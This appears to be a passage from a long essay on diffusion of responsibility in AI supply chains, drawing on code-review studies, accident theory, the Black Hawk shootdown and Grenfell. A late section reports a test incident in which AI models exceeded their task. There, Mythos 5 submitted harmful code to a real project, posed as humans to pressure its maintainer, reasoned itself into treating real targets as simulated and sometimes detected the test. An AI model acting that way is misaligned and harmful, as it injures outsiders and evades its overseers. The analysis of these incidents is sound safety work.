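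Sagan illustrated shirking with a numerical model, which Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, restates and then varies. A single guard is 75% effective. In Sagan's version, each added guard lowers everyone's individual effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead lets each added guard reduce it by a fixed proportion. With the same formula for combining checks as above, the effectiveness of the whole force comes out as follows:

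| Guards | Each loses 15 points per added guard | Each loses 15% per added guard | Each loses 5% per added guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, two guards are best and six are useless. Under Bunn's assumptions, adding guards helps a great deal at first and does little harm later. No public data showed which assumption was closest to the truth. Bunn considers the proportional versions more plausible because so many facilities employ large guard forces, though the facilities could all be making the same mistake.

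Extra guards may also make each guard more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, and Bunn argues that a stronger force would give them a reason to stay. A tool builder may likewise see little point in limiting a connector unless the deployer also requires approval.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulates a security force that keeps hiring guards whenever people feel unsafe. In the simulation, security can fall as the force grows because some guards secretly work for the attackers, a form of common-mode failure. Shirking wastes manpower and makes the infiltration problem worse. A simulation only shows what follows from its assumptions, but these results fit the arithmetic above, in which shared failures limit how much extra checkers can help and moderate loafing only slows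 the gain.

### Filters, connector checks and hostile tests

None of these experiments involved companies in an AI supply chain, so applying their results there requires inference. For example, an attacker might send messages designed to trick the clinic's assistant into revealing other patients' appointments. The provider may filter out such messages, the connector may refuse to open another patient's record, and the clinic may test hostile messages before launch and fix whatever gets through. Suppose the filter stops 70% of attacks, the connector stops half of the remainder, and the clinic's testing removes half of what is left. Then 7.5% of attacks succeed. If the clinic relies on the others and its testing removes only a quarter, 11.25% succeed. That is still much lower than the 30% that would get past the filter alone, but 50% higher than with the more thorough testing.

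A filter works the same way whether or not the connector has its own check, but the people who build these safeguards can reduce their effort because another company has a safeguard too. They might write fewer test cases or put off repairs. An inspector's lapse affects the image on the screen, while a weak test suite stays weak until someone revisits it.

A deployer who reads that a model has passed the provider's safety tests is somewhat like a second inspector who sees the first inspector's marks. The deployer could guard against complacency by running its own tests before reading the provider's results. The experiments give little reason to hide the results altogether. In the last quarter of the session, Cymek's teams found 70% of the targets when inspectors could not see each other's marks and 67% when the second inspector could see the first's. A deployer can also use the results to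 find out what the provider did not test and focus its own effort there.

The greater danger is probably that all three companies test with the same public list of hostile messages, in which case an attack missing from the list could get past every safeguard. Their checks also aren't true duplicates, because the provider's filter lacks information about which patient may see which record, while the connector may have it. Ghaffarzadegan reports that Apostolakis made a similar objection to Sagan, arguing that a single guard cannot necessarily do the whole job, so adding guards may not count as redundancy. If only one check can cover something, relaxing it leaves a gap however careful everyone else is.

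### Reviewing code that AI wrote

Code review is the best place to observe repeated checking in real software work. A developer submits a change, and a colleague reads it, comments on particular lines, and then approves it or asks for corrections. If an AI agent wrote the change, the reviewer may be the first person to read it closely.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, examined 11,429 reviews of agent-written changes on GitHub from the first seven months of 2025, by 400 people who had each done at least ten. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human-written changes in the same repositories fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient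 in general.

Reviewers may have learned that the agents deserved more trust, struggled with a backlog, or slipped into approving changes out of habit. Yu and colleagues think the best explanation is habit combined with a growing workload. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which they interpret as a sign of longer queues, not slower reading. They also found that reviewers whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most. Better code would produce the same pattern, since a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has little to comment on, and this weakens the correlation as evidence of habit. The agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality. The typical change stayed about the same size but could have contained fewer mistakes.

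Approval rates alone can't show whether a reviewer's reduced effort has made the software less safe. In an invented example, 100 of an agent's 1,000 changes are faulty. A reviewer catches 70 of these and approves the other 930 changes, including 30 faulty ones. Later the reviewer relaxes and catches only half of the faults. If the agent has meanwhile improved, so that only 50 of 1,000 changes are faulty, the reviewer approves 975 changes, including 25 faulty ones. If the agent hasn't improved, the reviewer approves 950 changes, including 50 faulty ones. Approvals rise in both cases, but the software gets slightly safer in the first and much less safe in the second.

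Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but the wording of those comments gives little sign of carelessness. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same data, measured how varied the vocabulary was, how much information the words carried, how often comments referred to specific code, and how often they asked for something. None of these measures declined steadily as reviewers gained experience, and the average comment stayed at about 17 or 18 words. Individual reviewers' comments did change, but in different directions. These results don't prove that reviewers were still reading carefully, since the people in the circuit-board study also looked busy while missing more.

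Other data suggest that oversight has grown. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of accepted agent-written changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the rate for human-written changes. They present this as the opposite of the habituation finding, but both could be true if people review a larger share of changes but look less closely at each one.

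Agarwal and colleagues also found that for 40.1% of agent-written changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent to write it. Agent-written changes get independent review more often than human-written ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less often if the developer counts as the author. Counting the developer as the author is more appropriate for calculating redundancy, because a developer who gave the agent a mistaken instruction may well overlook the same mistake in the code.

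### Loafing, overload or justified trust

None of the code review studies compared people who reviewed alone with people who shared a review, so none of them measured social loafing. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, and the results point more toward overload. Some of the developers were asked to compare their work with the time before AI-assisted coding. Of those who answered, 47% said they now more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to, and 19% said this happened less often. Justified trust doesn't explain that answer well, because reviewers who trusted the code wouldn't wish they had checked it more thoroughly. Overly large changes had become more common for 60% and less common for 13%, while 42% more often felt pressure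 to review faster and 13% felt it less often.

These are self-reports, and only about 9% of the developers invited took part. Developers who fall short of their own wishes also aren't necessarily doing worse than before. When asked about AI tools that help with reviewing, 78% of respondents said the tools had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4% said the tools had made it worse.

Some developers interviewed by Newman and colleagues described something closer to loafing by code authors. One complained that authors submit whatever the agent produced and expect "other people to be the checks and balances." The survey only partly supports this. Developers more often met authors who couldn't explain their own changes, but they reported no significant increase in problems that the author should have caught. If authors relaxed because they expected a review, and reviewers relaxed because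 an AI tool had already checked the code, the result could approach the case of two checkers who each find 45% of the faults.

Less scrutiny can still be the right response to better code. An extra hour of review finds fewer faults when there are fewer to find, and the reviewer may do more good elsewhere. But to judge this, the reviewer needs some idea of how often the agent is wrong. In a workshop reported in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026), 17 developers listed problems in reviewing AI-written changes and voted on them. Problems of trust received 12 of the 17 votes for "dangerous." The developers mentioned both trusting too little and trusting too much. Part of the difficulty is that an agent presents risky and routine code with the same confidence.

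Reviewers' trust in an agent can also become outdated when a provider replaces the model behind it, and reviewers who have cut back their checks may be slow to notice. Airports face a similar problem with baggage screeners, who almost never see a real weapon, so airports insert fake threats into the X-ray images. Bunn likewise proposed using mock attacks on nuclear sites to learn how the number of guards affects their performance. A software team could plant known faults in agent-written changes, remove them before release, and compare how many its reviewers catch when they believe they are checking alone and when they expect a colleague to check too. A lower catch rate with a colleague would be direct evidence of loafing. Repeating the test after each model update would help the team judge whether it could still safely review less closely.

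## Organizational accidents and the problem of many hands

Planted faults can show whether reviewers have relaxed, but some failures have little to do with effort. Even if each team in the booking example had tested its own part thoroughly and felt fully responsible for it, patients would still have arrived a day late.

### Harm without an owner

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands, the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed. Thompson was writing about governments, in which many officials draft, amend, approve and carry out a single policy. Blaming the minister in charge can mean blaming someone for something they could not have known, while blaming the whole group holds nobody in particular responsible. Thompson preferred to judge officials individually,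 by asking whether their acts or omissions helped cause the outcome and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them. He did not accept the excuse that someone else would have done the same.

Judging each person separately can still leave no one responsible for a harm. Suppose an AI product passes every request through ten components from ten companies, and each component handles 99% of requests correctly, as its company promised. If the failures are independent and every component has to work, the product handles only about 90% of requests correctly, even though every company kept its promise. Someone should have calculated this before combining the components, but it is hard to say who if no company was responsible for checking the whole product.

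Diffusion of responsibility weakens people's sense of duty, but the problem of many hands, which is the difficulty of linking an outcome to particular people, can arise even when that sense is intact. Appealing to the conscience of the clinic's engineers might overcome diffusion, but they still would not know that the provider had changed its date format. The two problems can also make each other worse. An engineer who expects that nobody will trace a failure to a particular team has less reason to guard against it.

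The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied Thompson's idea to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). Groups write software, often across several companies and partly from older code, so the person whose action sets off a failure is often not the one who made the important decisions. Nissenbaum's main example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Its programmers had reused code from an earlier machine. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the accidents, found that the earlier machine had one of the same faults, but its hardware locks had prevented any overdose. The Therac-25 relied on software instead. The programmers, the engineers who left out the locks and the company that at first dismissed the hospitals' reports all contributed to the accidents.

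Nissenbaum named three further barriers to accountability: treating bugs as unavoidable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software while disclaiming liability for it. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, argue that some AI systems leave nobody to hold accountable, however hard anyone tries. They drew up 20 warning signs from 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, and found 17 of them in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code. The agent used an invented human identity, and nobody could identify the person running it. Nguyen and colleagues accept that changing the arrangements could make accountability possible again. If coding sites let agents act only under a registered operator's name, the maintainer would have had someone to complain about. Their argument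 therefore seems to support making someone answerable beforehand more than giving up on accountability.

### Latent conditions, deviance and drift

Three theories explain how competent people can produce an accident together. In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), the psychologist James Reason distinguishes active failures from latent conditions. An active failure is a mistake by someone in direct contact with the system, such as a pilot or nurse, and its effects appear almost at once. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers, managers and regulators create, and they may do no harm for years. Reason pictured an organization's defenses as slices of Swiss cheese. An accident occurs when the holes line up. The Therac-25's lack of hardware locks was one such hole.

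The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in these joints as early as 1981. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan describes how they analyzed each new sign of damage, decided that the risk was acceptable, and then used the next safe flight as evidence that they had been right. She calls this the normalization of deviance. In her account, managers followed the official procedures, under which what had once looked like a fault gradually became acceptable. She rejected the popular view that they had knowingly broken the rules to keep to a schedule.

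Scott Snook, a US Army officer and scholar of organizations, introduced the idea of practical drift in *Friendly Fire* (2000), his study of a shootdown over Iraq. Planners write rules for a whole operation, but each unit adapts the ones that don't suit its daily work. This does no harm while the units have little to do with one another. When they suddenly have to coordinate, each works in its own way but expects the others to follow the written rules.

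An investigator could tell the mechanisms apart by the traces they leave:

| Mechanism | What the investigator should find | What it might look like in the booking example |
|---|---|---|
| Latent conditions | A weakness that existed long before the final mistake and would have caught out other people too | The application has never compared the booked date with the date the patient named |
| Normalization of deviance | Warning signs that people reviewed and accepted because nothing serious had followed | Earlier updates moved a few bookings, and the team closed each report as minor |
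| Practical drift | Daily practice that departs from the written rules, in groups that expect each other to follow them | The contract requires notice of format changes, but the provider stopped giving it long ago |

The remedies differ. An automatic date check would remove the latent condition. To catch normalization, someone would have to review the minor reports together, perhaps someone who had not approved the earlier ones. To address drift, each company would need to compare what it does with what its partners think it does.

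These theories explain accidents more easily than they predict them. Almost any organization has outdated rules, unresolved warnings and weak checks, and investigators look for them mostly after a disaster, so finding a latent condition in the records doesn't prove it caused the accident. Comparing organizations that failed with similar ones that didn't would provide better evidence, but large accidents are too rare and too varied to make this easy.

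### Whether some accidents are normal

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that better management could prevent every accident. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he described two dangerous properties of a system. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that the designers didn't plan and the operators can't easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one event quickly leads to the next and leaves little time to intervene. Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, small failures will eventually combine into an accident however careful people are. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, even if they are rare. Extra safeguards may add to the danger because they give the system more parts that can interact.

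Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, answered by studying organizations that seemed likely to have frequent disasters but rarely did. These high-reliability organizations included air traffic control centers and US Navy aircraft carriers. On the carriers, the researchers found constant training and overlapping checks. In an emergency, decisions passed from the most senior person to the one who knew most about the problem, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing.

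Neither side has settled the matter. The Berkeley researchers chose organizations for their good records, so they could not show that less safe organizations lacked the same habits. Leveson and colleagues later objected that air traffic control is not really a counterexample, since controllers loosen the coupling by keeping planes miles apart. Perrow's theory is hard to refute because it sets no date by which an accident must happen, so decades of safety don't contradict it. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the history of American nuclear weapons. There had been no accidental detonation, as the optimists would expect, but Sagan uncovered so many close calls that he thought Perrow had the better explanation.

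The booking assistant is complex in Perrow's sense, because nobody planned for the new date format to interact with the conversion to local time. It is not tightly coupled, though, because days may pass between the wrong booking and the appointment, and a confirmation message would give the patient a chance to notice. An agent that pays an invoice as soon as it arrives leaves no such time to catch an error. Many composite systems act without waiting for a person's approval, although requiring it would be an easy way to loosen the coupling.

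Composite systems also lack some of what made the carriers safe. Everyone on a carrier works under one captain, trains together and hears about near misses. A junior engineer at the clinic can't stop the provider's update and may never learn that another clinic had trouble with it.

### The Black Hawk shootdown

On April 14, 1994, in clear weather, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The fighters were enforcing a no-fly zone to protect the Kurdish population, and the helicopters were carrying members of the same international operation. An AWACS radar plane was flying nearby with a crew of 19, whose job included tracking friendly aircraft.

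The Air Force published the findings of its investigation that summer, and Snook later used its evidence and testimony for *Friendly Fire*. About eight minutes passed between the lead pilot's first radar contact and the missiles. Four groups could have prevented the attack, some of them well before that morning:

| Group | What it could have done | Why it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters staff | Given the fighter pilots the helicopters' times and routes | The Air Force staff who planned the flights had never properly included the Army's helicopters |
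| Helicopter crews | Waited for fighters to check the zone, and used the radio frequency and identification code meant for it | They were used to entering early and staying on another frequency, and nobody had told them that the zone had its own code |
| AWACS crew | Warned the pilots that friendly helicopters were in the area | One controller dealt with the helicopters and another with the fighters, and neither joined up the two pictures |
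| Fighter pilots | Made a slower pass, or asked directly whether the helicopters could be friendly | They expected no friendly aircraft in the zone before them and took the Black Hawks for Iraqi Hinds |

The lead pilot reported seeing two Hinds, a Soviet-built helicopter that Iraq used. The second pilot radioed only that he saw two helicopters, but the lead pilot took this as confirmation that they were Hinds. The Black Hawks carried external fuel tanks that made them look more like Hinds from above. The fighters had also sent two kinds of electronic signal that should have drawn a friendly reply. One used the code that the helicopter crews didn't have, and investigators never fully explained why the other failed.

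Diffusion of responsibility is the most plausible explanation for why nobody on the AWACS intervened. Several people on board had the information or the authority to do so, and in their testimony they disagreed about whose job it had been to look after the helicopters. Snook attributes their inaction partly to diffuse responsibility. But he had to rely on their later accounts, given when some of them faced possible punishment and had reason to describe the job as somebody else's.

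Diffusion explains much less about the other groups. The fighter pilots did act, and nothing suggests that they felt too little responsibility for the zone. They relied on a rule that fighters entered the zone first, which the helicopter crews had long since stopped following. This mismatch fits Snook's account of practical drift, and it did no harm until the fighters and helicopters met. Reason's theory fits the headquarters staff, who had failed to coordinate with the Army for years. A more alert AWACS crew might have saved the helicopters that day, but the next crew would have started with the same incomplete orders.

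A court-martial tried only one person, an AWACS officer, and acquitted him. No court held anyone responsible for the 26 deaths, even though investigators could name most of the people involved and say what each had done. Prosecutors likewise charged only the safety driver after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018.

### The Grenfell Tower fire

On June 14, 2017, a kitchen fire in Grenfell Tower, a block of public housing in London, spread to the outside of the building and killed 72 people. A refurbishment completed the year before had covered the tower in aluminum panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. The public inquiry under Martin Moore-Bick concluded in 2019 that these panels were the main reason the fire spread so fast. In its final 2024 report, the inquiry described how the panels came to be there.

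The architect, Studio E, had little experience of cladding a tall building and expected specialists to check that the panels were safe. One of those specialists was Harley, the subcontractor that designed and installed the cladding, but Harley relied on others to raise any problem with fire safety. The main contractor, Rydon, relied on both companies. The borough's understaffed building inspectors approved the work without asking for the information they needed. The inquiry found that everyone involved in choosing the materials thought someone else was responsible for whether the materials were safe.

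A report by the fire consultant Exova shows how the gap persisted. In 2013, Exova wrote that the refurbishment would not make the outside of the building more dangerous, and that a later version of the report would confirm this. Exova never produced the later version, and neither the client, the architect nor the contractor insisted on getting it. Rydon didn't appoint Exova, or any other fire consultant, to finish the work. The file still contained a fire expert's report, much as the three checklists in the booking example would all show a completed test.

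The manufacturers made matters worse by withholding what they knew. The inquiry found that Arconic, which made the panels, had concealed from the market how badly they performed in fire tests when bent into the box shape used on the tower. Celotex, which made most of the insulation, had added fire-resistant boards to a test and then marketed its product misleadingly. Government officials had known since a test in 2001, sixteen years before the fire, that panels with this kind of core burned violently, but they neither published the result nor tightened the guidance, which left in place what Reason calls a latent condition.

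The Grenfell inquiry held Studio E, Harley, Rydon, Exova and the building inspectors each responsible to a considerable degree, and it called the manufacturers' conduct dishonest. It judged each party separately, as Thompson recommended, and found that having many contributors didn't excuse them. The fire was therefore not a case of many diligent people producing a harm that nobody could have foreseen. It also doesn't show that each company would have checked more carefully working alone. Some lacked the competence to recognize the danger, and a stronger sense of responsibility would have helped only if it had led them to seek advice.

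Parliament responded with the Building Safety Act 2022, and regulations under it took effect in October 2023. The new rules spread duties across the chain but name one party for each stage of the work:

- The client must make suitable arrangements for the project and appoint competent people.
- The principal designer must plan, manage and monitor the design work so that the finished building would comply with the regulations.
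- The principal contractor has the same duty for the construction work.
- For residential buildings at least 18 meters or seven stories high, a national regulator must approve the design before construction begins and the building before people move in.
- Once people live in such a building, a principal accountable person must assess and manage the risk of fire and structural failure.

Another part of the act lets owners and residents claim against makers of construction products who broke product rules or made misleading statements, if this left homes unfit to live in. A principal designer is now responsible for the safety of the design as a whole, although individual designers keep their own duties. The equivalent for the booking assistant would be a named party responsible for making sure that the model, connector and application work together. It is too early to know whether such duties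 prevent fires. In 2024 the inquiry still found regulation too fragmented and recommended a single regulator for construction.

### The UK AI Security Institute test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was measuring how well seven AI models could break into simulated computer networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the models went beyond the test in 10 of 122 runs and took 19 actions against real people and organizations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted harmful code to a real open-source project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

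#### The model

Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions, which occurred in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in a combined 44 runs. This comparison is rough because the instructions varied from run to run. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, putting eight models through the same 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outside party in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while no other model did so in more than 8%, so the test conditions alone can't explain what happened.

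Järviniemi and colleagues also recreated the original case from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code. They added up to 16 statements to the model's record of earlier work, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Even with all 16, the model continued in each of the 25 reruns. When they asked it directly under the same conditions, it usually answered that continuing would harm a real person. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack reduced the number of reruns in which it continued to three in 25.

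Anthropic's reruns suggest that the timing of information about harm matters. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026), Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of reruns from an early point, but in 13% when Anthropic had edited its earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped in 5% of reruns with a similar edit and 2% without one. The two investigations are consistent if such information works mainly before the model has settled on a plan.

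Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for concluding that its target was part of the simulation, and never gave comparably bad reasons for the opposite conclusion. They suspect that training rewarded reasoning that let the model finish its task, but they lacked the training data to check. Newer Anthropic models attacked far less often in the simulated scenarios. They also recognized more often that they were in a test of their behavior, so the improvement may not carry over to real use.

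#### The test setup

UK AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks to measure the models' maximum capabilities. Its instructions didn't forbid using the internet against outsiders. In some runs, the instructions also mistakenly ruled out the intended solution. One was the run with the fake identities, and Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic judged legitimate success in it to be "very difficult, if not impossible." But UK AISI found that models also went beyond their task in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the error was not the only cause.

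The setup also allowed separate runs to influence one another. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same task, and later agents found and used accounts and materials it had left behind. Several runs that look like independent failures may therefore share a cause. Perrow would call this an unplanned interaction, and it means that counting runs overstates the independent evidence about the model.

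Internet access was the only condition that all of these actions needed to reach an outsider. AISI could have restricted it without knowing anything about how Anthropic had trained the model. UK AISI accepts in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

#### The monitoring

The actions took place between July 25 and July 28. AISI had no real-time monitoring of the tests and discovered the problem when its general network monitoring picked up unusual traffic. Staff then stopped all the runs within about an hour. Earlier detection could have spared the maintainer much of the pressure, though it would not have changed what the model tried to do.

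The type of monitor would also have mattered. Bot Mutiny reports Anthropic's view that the safeguards on its public model Fable 5 would have flagged the behavior immediately. In a separate incident, however, one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed similar behavior, because the model's mistaken reasoning made the actions look legitimate. A monitor that relies on the model's explanation can share the model's blind spot, just as two test teams can share one if both set their computers to UTC. Checking where network traffic goes avoids that weakness.

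People were the last defense. UK AISI credits the maintainer who refused the code and a member of the public who suspected it and examined it in an isolated environment. The second person was a bystander with no assigned duty to act. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance, and that a more capable agent might not have failed.

### What the older accidents explain

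The internet access AISI gave models in its tests fits Reason's latent condition well. The institute had judged the risk acceptable for earlier, weaker models, and it admits it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Whichever model came next would have had the same access. The case also resembles normalization of deviance, since past tests without trouble made the arrangement seem safe. But Vaughan's theory also requires warning signs that people examined and accepted, and AISI describes the behavior as new. Practical drift fits worst, because open internet access was AISI's standard practice for such tests, and nobody had quietly departed from a stricter rule.

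The division of work between the two organizations more closely resembles Grenfell. AISI had not thought it necessary to forbid attacks on outsiders, because it expected the training developers gave their models to prevent them. Anthropic supplied the model but didn't run the test, and the safeguards it normally provides were off. Each part of this arrangement had a reason, but together they left the model's own restraint as the main protection for outsiders.

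Anthropic's other incidents that year are a clearer example of many hands. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models broke into real systems during tests built by an outside partner. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it, and for months nobody compared the instructions with the environment. One case dated from January, and Anthropic found it only in August, after its first search had missed a set of records. At AISI, by contrast, a single organization had chosen both the access and the instructions, so it isn't hard to say who was responsible for the setup.

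In Reason's model, a failure gets through when holes in the defenses happen to line up. AI agents differ from the causes of older accidents, such as fires, because an agent that fails at one approach may try another. If each attempt had a 1% chance of getting past the defenses and the attempts were independent, 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. A safeguard that stops 99% of accidental errors could therefore be much weaker against a persistent agent. Limiting the number of attempts, or stopping the run after the first attempt outside the agent's scope, would reduce this risk.

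Deception is a less clear-cut difference, since Arconic concealed its test results from builders and Mythos 5 posed as a human to a maintainer. But the people at Arconic could answer for what they did, whereas a model can't, so questions about its conduct go to Anthropic, which trained it, and to AISI, which decided what it could reach. Both investigated themselves, although AISI has also given the evaluator METR access to the records for an independent review.

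Investigators of AI incidents can rerun the events, unlike those who studied the shootdown and the fire. No one could repeat the flight over Iraq with a different AWACS crew, so Snook had to infer what would have changed the outcome. AISI and Anthropic could change one piece of information at a time and count how often the attack continued. Their reruns used simulated responses, which the models sometimes detected, so the percentages may not match behavior on the real internet. After a near miss, a deployer that keeps detailed logs could use the same method to find out whether a clearer instruction would have prevented it, or whether only a restriction on the connector would have.

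## Modularity and where AI engineers think their job ends

Investigators who rerun an AI incident can examine the whole system, but the engineers who built it usually knew only their own part, and had divided the work so that they wouldn't need to know more. Modularity means building a system from parts that people can make and use without knowing how the other parts work inside. Large software would hardly be possible without it, but it also hides some of what engineers need to know to foresee harm elsewhere in the system.

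### Why engineers hide information from one another

In 1972 the computer scientist David Parnas proposed that each part of a program, or module, should hide one design decision that is likely to change. Other modules should depend only on its interface, a short description of what it accepts and returns. His example was a program that turned lines of text into an alphabetical index. Changing how the program stored the lines meant changing every module when each module handled one step of the process, but only one module when storage had its own.

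Parnas called this information hiding. Engineers value it because they can work in parallel, specialize, and repair one part without reading the rest, but these gains aren't automatic. *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) reviews the research on modular software. Some studies found that it needs fewer repairs and is easier to repair. Others found that too many small modules cause errors where the modules meet, and that hidden information makes an interface hard to change later.

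Information hiding is safe only if the interface covers everything that other people need to know. In the booking example it didn't. Teams following Parnas's rule would tend to hide details like the new date format and the conversion to local time, but only someone who knew about both could have foreseen the wrong bookings.

AI models are also harder to separate than ordinary software. In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) contrast Lego bricks, which keep their shape when joined, with a blended soup. When a company trains an existing model further on its own data, nobody can tell from the result which ingredient produced which behavior. They also prove, for a simplified mathematical model, that a company can remove a fairness constraint the provider built in, but that doing so makes the company's own goals harder to meet. The soup comparison suits further training better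 than it suits connectors. The clinic could swap its calendar connector for another one and check whether the dates come out right, but it can't take one batch of training data back out of the model.

### What 27 AI engineers said

In interviews by Widder and Nafus, engineers took responsibility only for the components they controlled. The researchers asked 27 people who build AI about guidelines that call on engineers to consider how their systems might cause harm. Participants included employees of eight companies, from small startups to multinationals with more than 100,000 workers, as well as four university researchers and seven open-source contributors. They came from North America, Asia, Europe and Africa, and all but one were men. Widder and Nafus recruited partly through existing contacts and participants' suggestions, so the interviews can show what kinds of reasoning exist but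 not how common each kind is.

An academic working far upstream had developed a general procedure for optimizing models and was pleased that it had endless possible uses. When the interviewer asked whether any of those uses worried him, he could think only of the general ways people abuse machine learning. One upstream participant compared the work to building machines that make pipe. If a customer turns the pipe into gun barrels, the machine's maker didn't make the gun and doesn't know how to prevent the harm.

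An engineer in the middle of the chain assembled translation demos from existing open-source parts. He didn't take full responsibility for the framework he used because others had built it. He also didn't check the translations for bias, because his demos were meant to show speed and accuracy and he expected the next engineer to know about bias. He believed final responsibility lay with the client who put the service into use.

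Downstream, a technical lead built virtual reality software for the defense industry. His company vetted its customers, and he worried that flaws in the code would make the company look bad. But program managers dealt with the users, which let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects", and he thought engineers should stay out of those conversations. He didn't trust Facebook, so he was also uneasy about depending on its headsets.

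These engineers readily acknowledged that AI can do harm. Widder and Nafus thought the translation engineer was stating what he took to be a fact, not making an excuse. Unlike the students in the seizure experiment, who knew that they and the other listeners could all help, he thought the duty belonged to the client and had never been his. Telling such an engineer that everyone shares responsibility for safety would probably change little, because he already believes it is someone else's job. If the client believes that the supplier has checked for bias, neither of them does the check.

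Other programmers do think users' safety depends on their own work. Wijayarathna and Arachchilage (2018), in *Am I Responsible for End-User's Security?*, gave 40 programmers a security task, such as protecting stored passwords with a ready-made library. They then asked whether users' security depended on how the programmer had done the task or only on the library. Twenty-four said both, six said only their own work, and ten said only the library. Yet most had apparently not tested what they wrote, for lack of time or knowledge. The question was about causal responsibility, so a programmer could answer "my work" and still think someone else should run the tests. The programmers had also just received an explicit security task, while nobody had asked the translation engineer to look for bias.

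### What widens the distance and what narrows it

Division of labor kept some of Widder and Nafus's participants away from people who might suffer harm. One said that nobody had given him time for responsible AI, so he didn't work on it. At another company, software engineers often filled out the ethics assessments, although a colleague who talked to customers thought he himself might have more to contribute. A student building software to detect cancer didn't know what the X-ray machine looked like, so he couldn't judge the limits of his images.

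Growth further distanced companies from their customers. A participant whose company was about to release its product publicly knew the current clients and believed that none of them did harm, but he doubted that anyone could keep track of 10,000. The virtual reality company had met most of its customers in person but expected to stop doing so as it grew. Some participants saw ethics as an obstacle to growth, because raising it with every customer might drive customers away. One participant, however, thought that big companies should answer for unintended effects because they have the resources to look for them.

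Status decided who did the remaining work. Teams often had contractors write model cards, which describe a model's uses and limits. In one team, the administrative steps before a release fell to a woman who felt pigeonholed. A contractor who is there for a few months may fill in the model card correctly but is poorly placed to delay the release over what the card reveals.

Concern about reputation had the opposite effect. One company canceled a contract after news reports about a customer's unethical use of its software, and a participant attributed the decision to the effect on profits. Another participant said friends and family had asked him whether his work helped drones kill people. Although he worked on a general-purpose framework, he felt he couldn't deny it.

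Engineers found harm harder to ignore when they had contact with users, or even with data about them. Members of a team building a body scanner scanned one another, talked about how it felt, and changed the design after trials with users. An engineer at another company watched a client's videos of garment workers, who worked from six in the morning to nine at night. The client called the project "object tracking", but she realized that the system would report people for taking breaks. Her team gave the project low priority until the client lost interest.

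Nearly half of the participants mentioned privacy laws or similar rules in their industry or company. These rules gave engineers a shared vocabulary and a process to follow, though mainly for harms that the public already knew about. A researcher working for the military worried more about measurable bias in weapons software than about whom his customers chose to target.

This evidence is mostly about what engineers feel responsible for, with a few anecdotes about what they did. Widder and Nafus didn't measure whether any product became safer. They also had no comparison group of engineers who worked less modularly, so they can't show that modularity caused the attitudes they heard. Time pressure and profit, which they acknowledge as influences, might have produced much the same attitudes, with engineers citing modularity as a respectable reason for them.

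### Newer evidence, with coding agents

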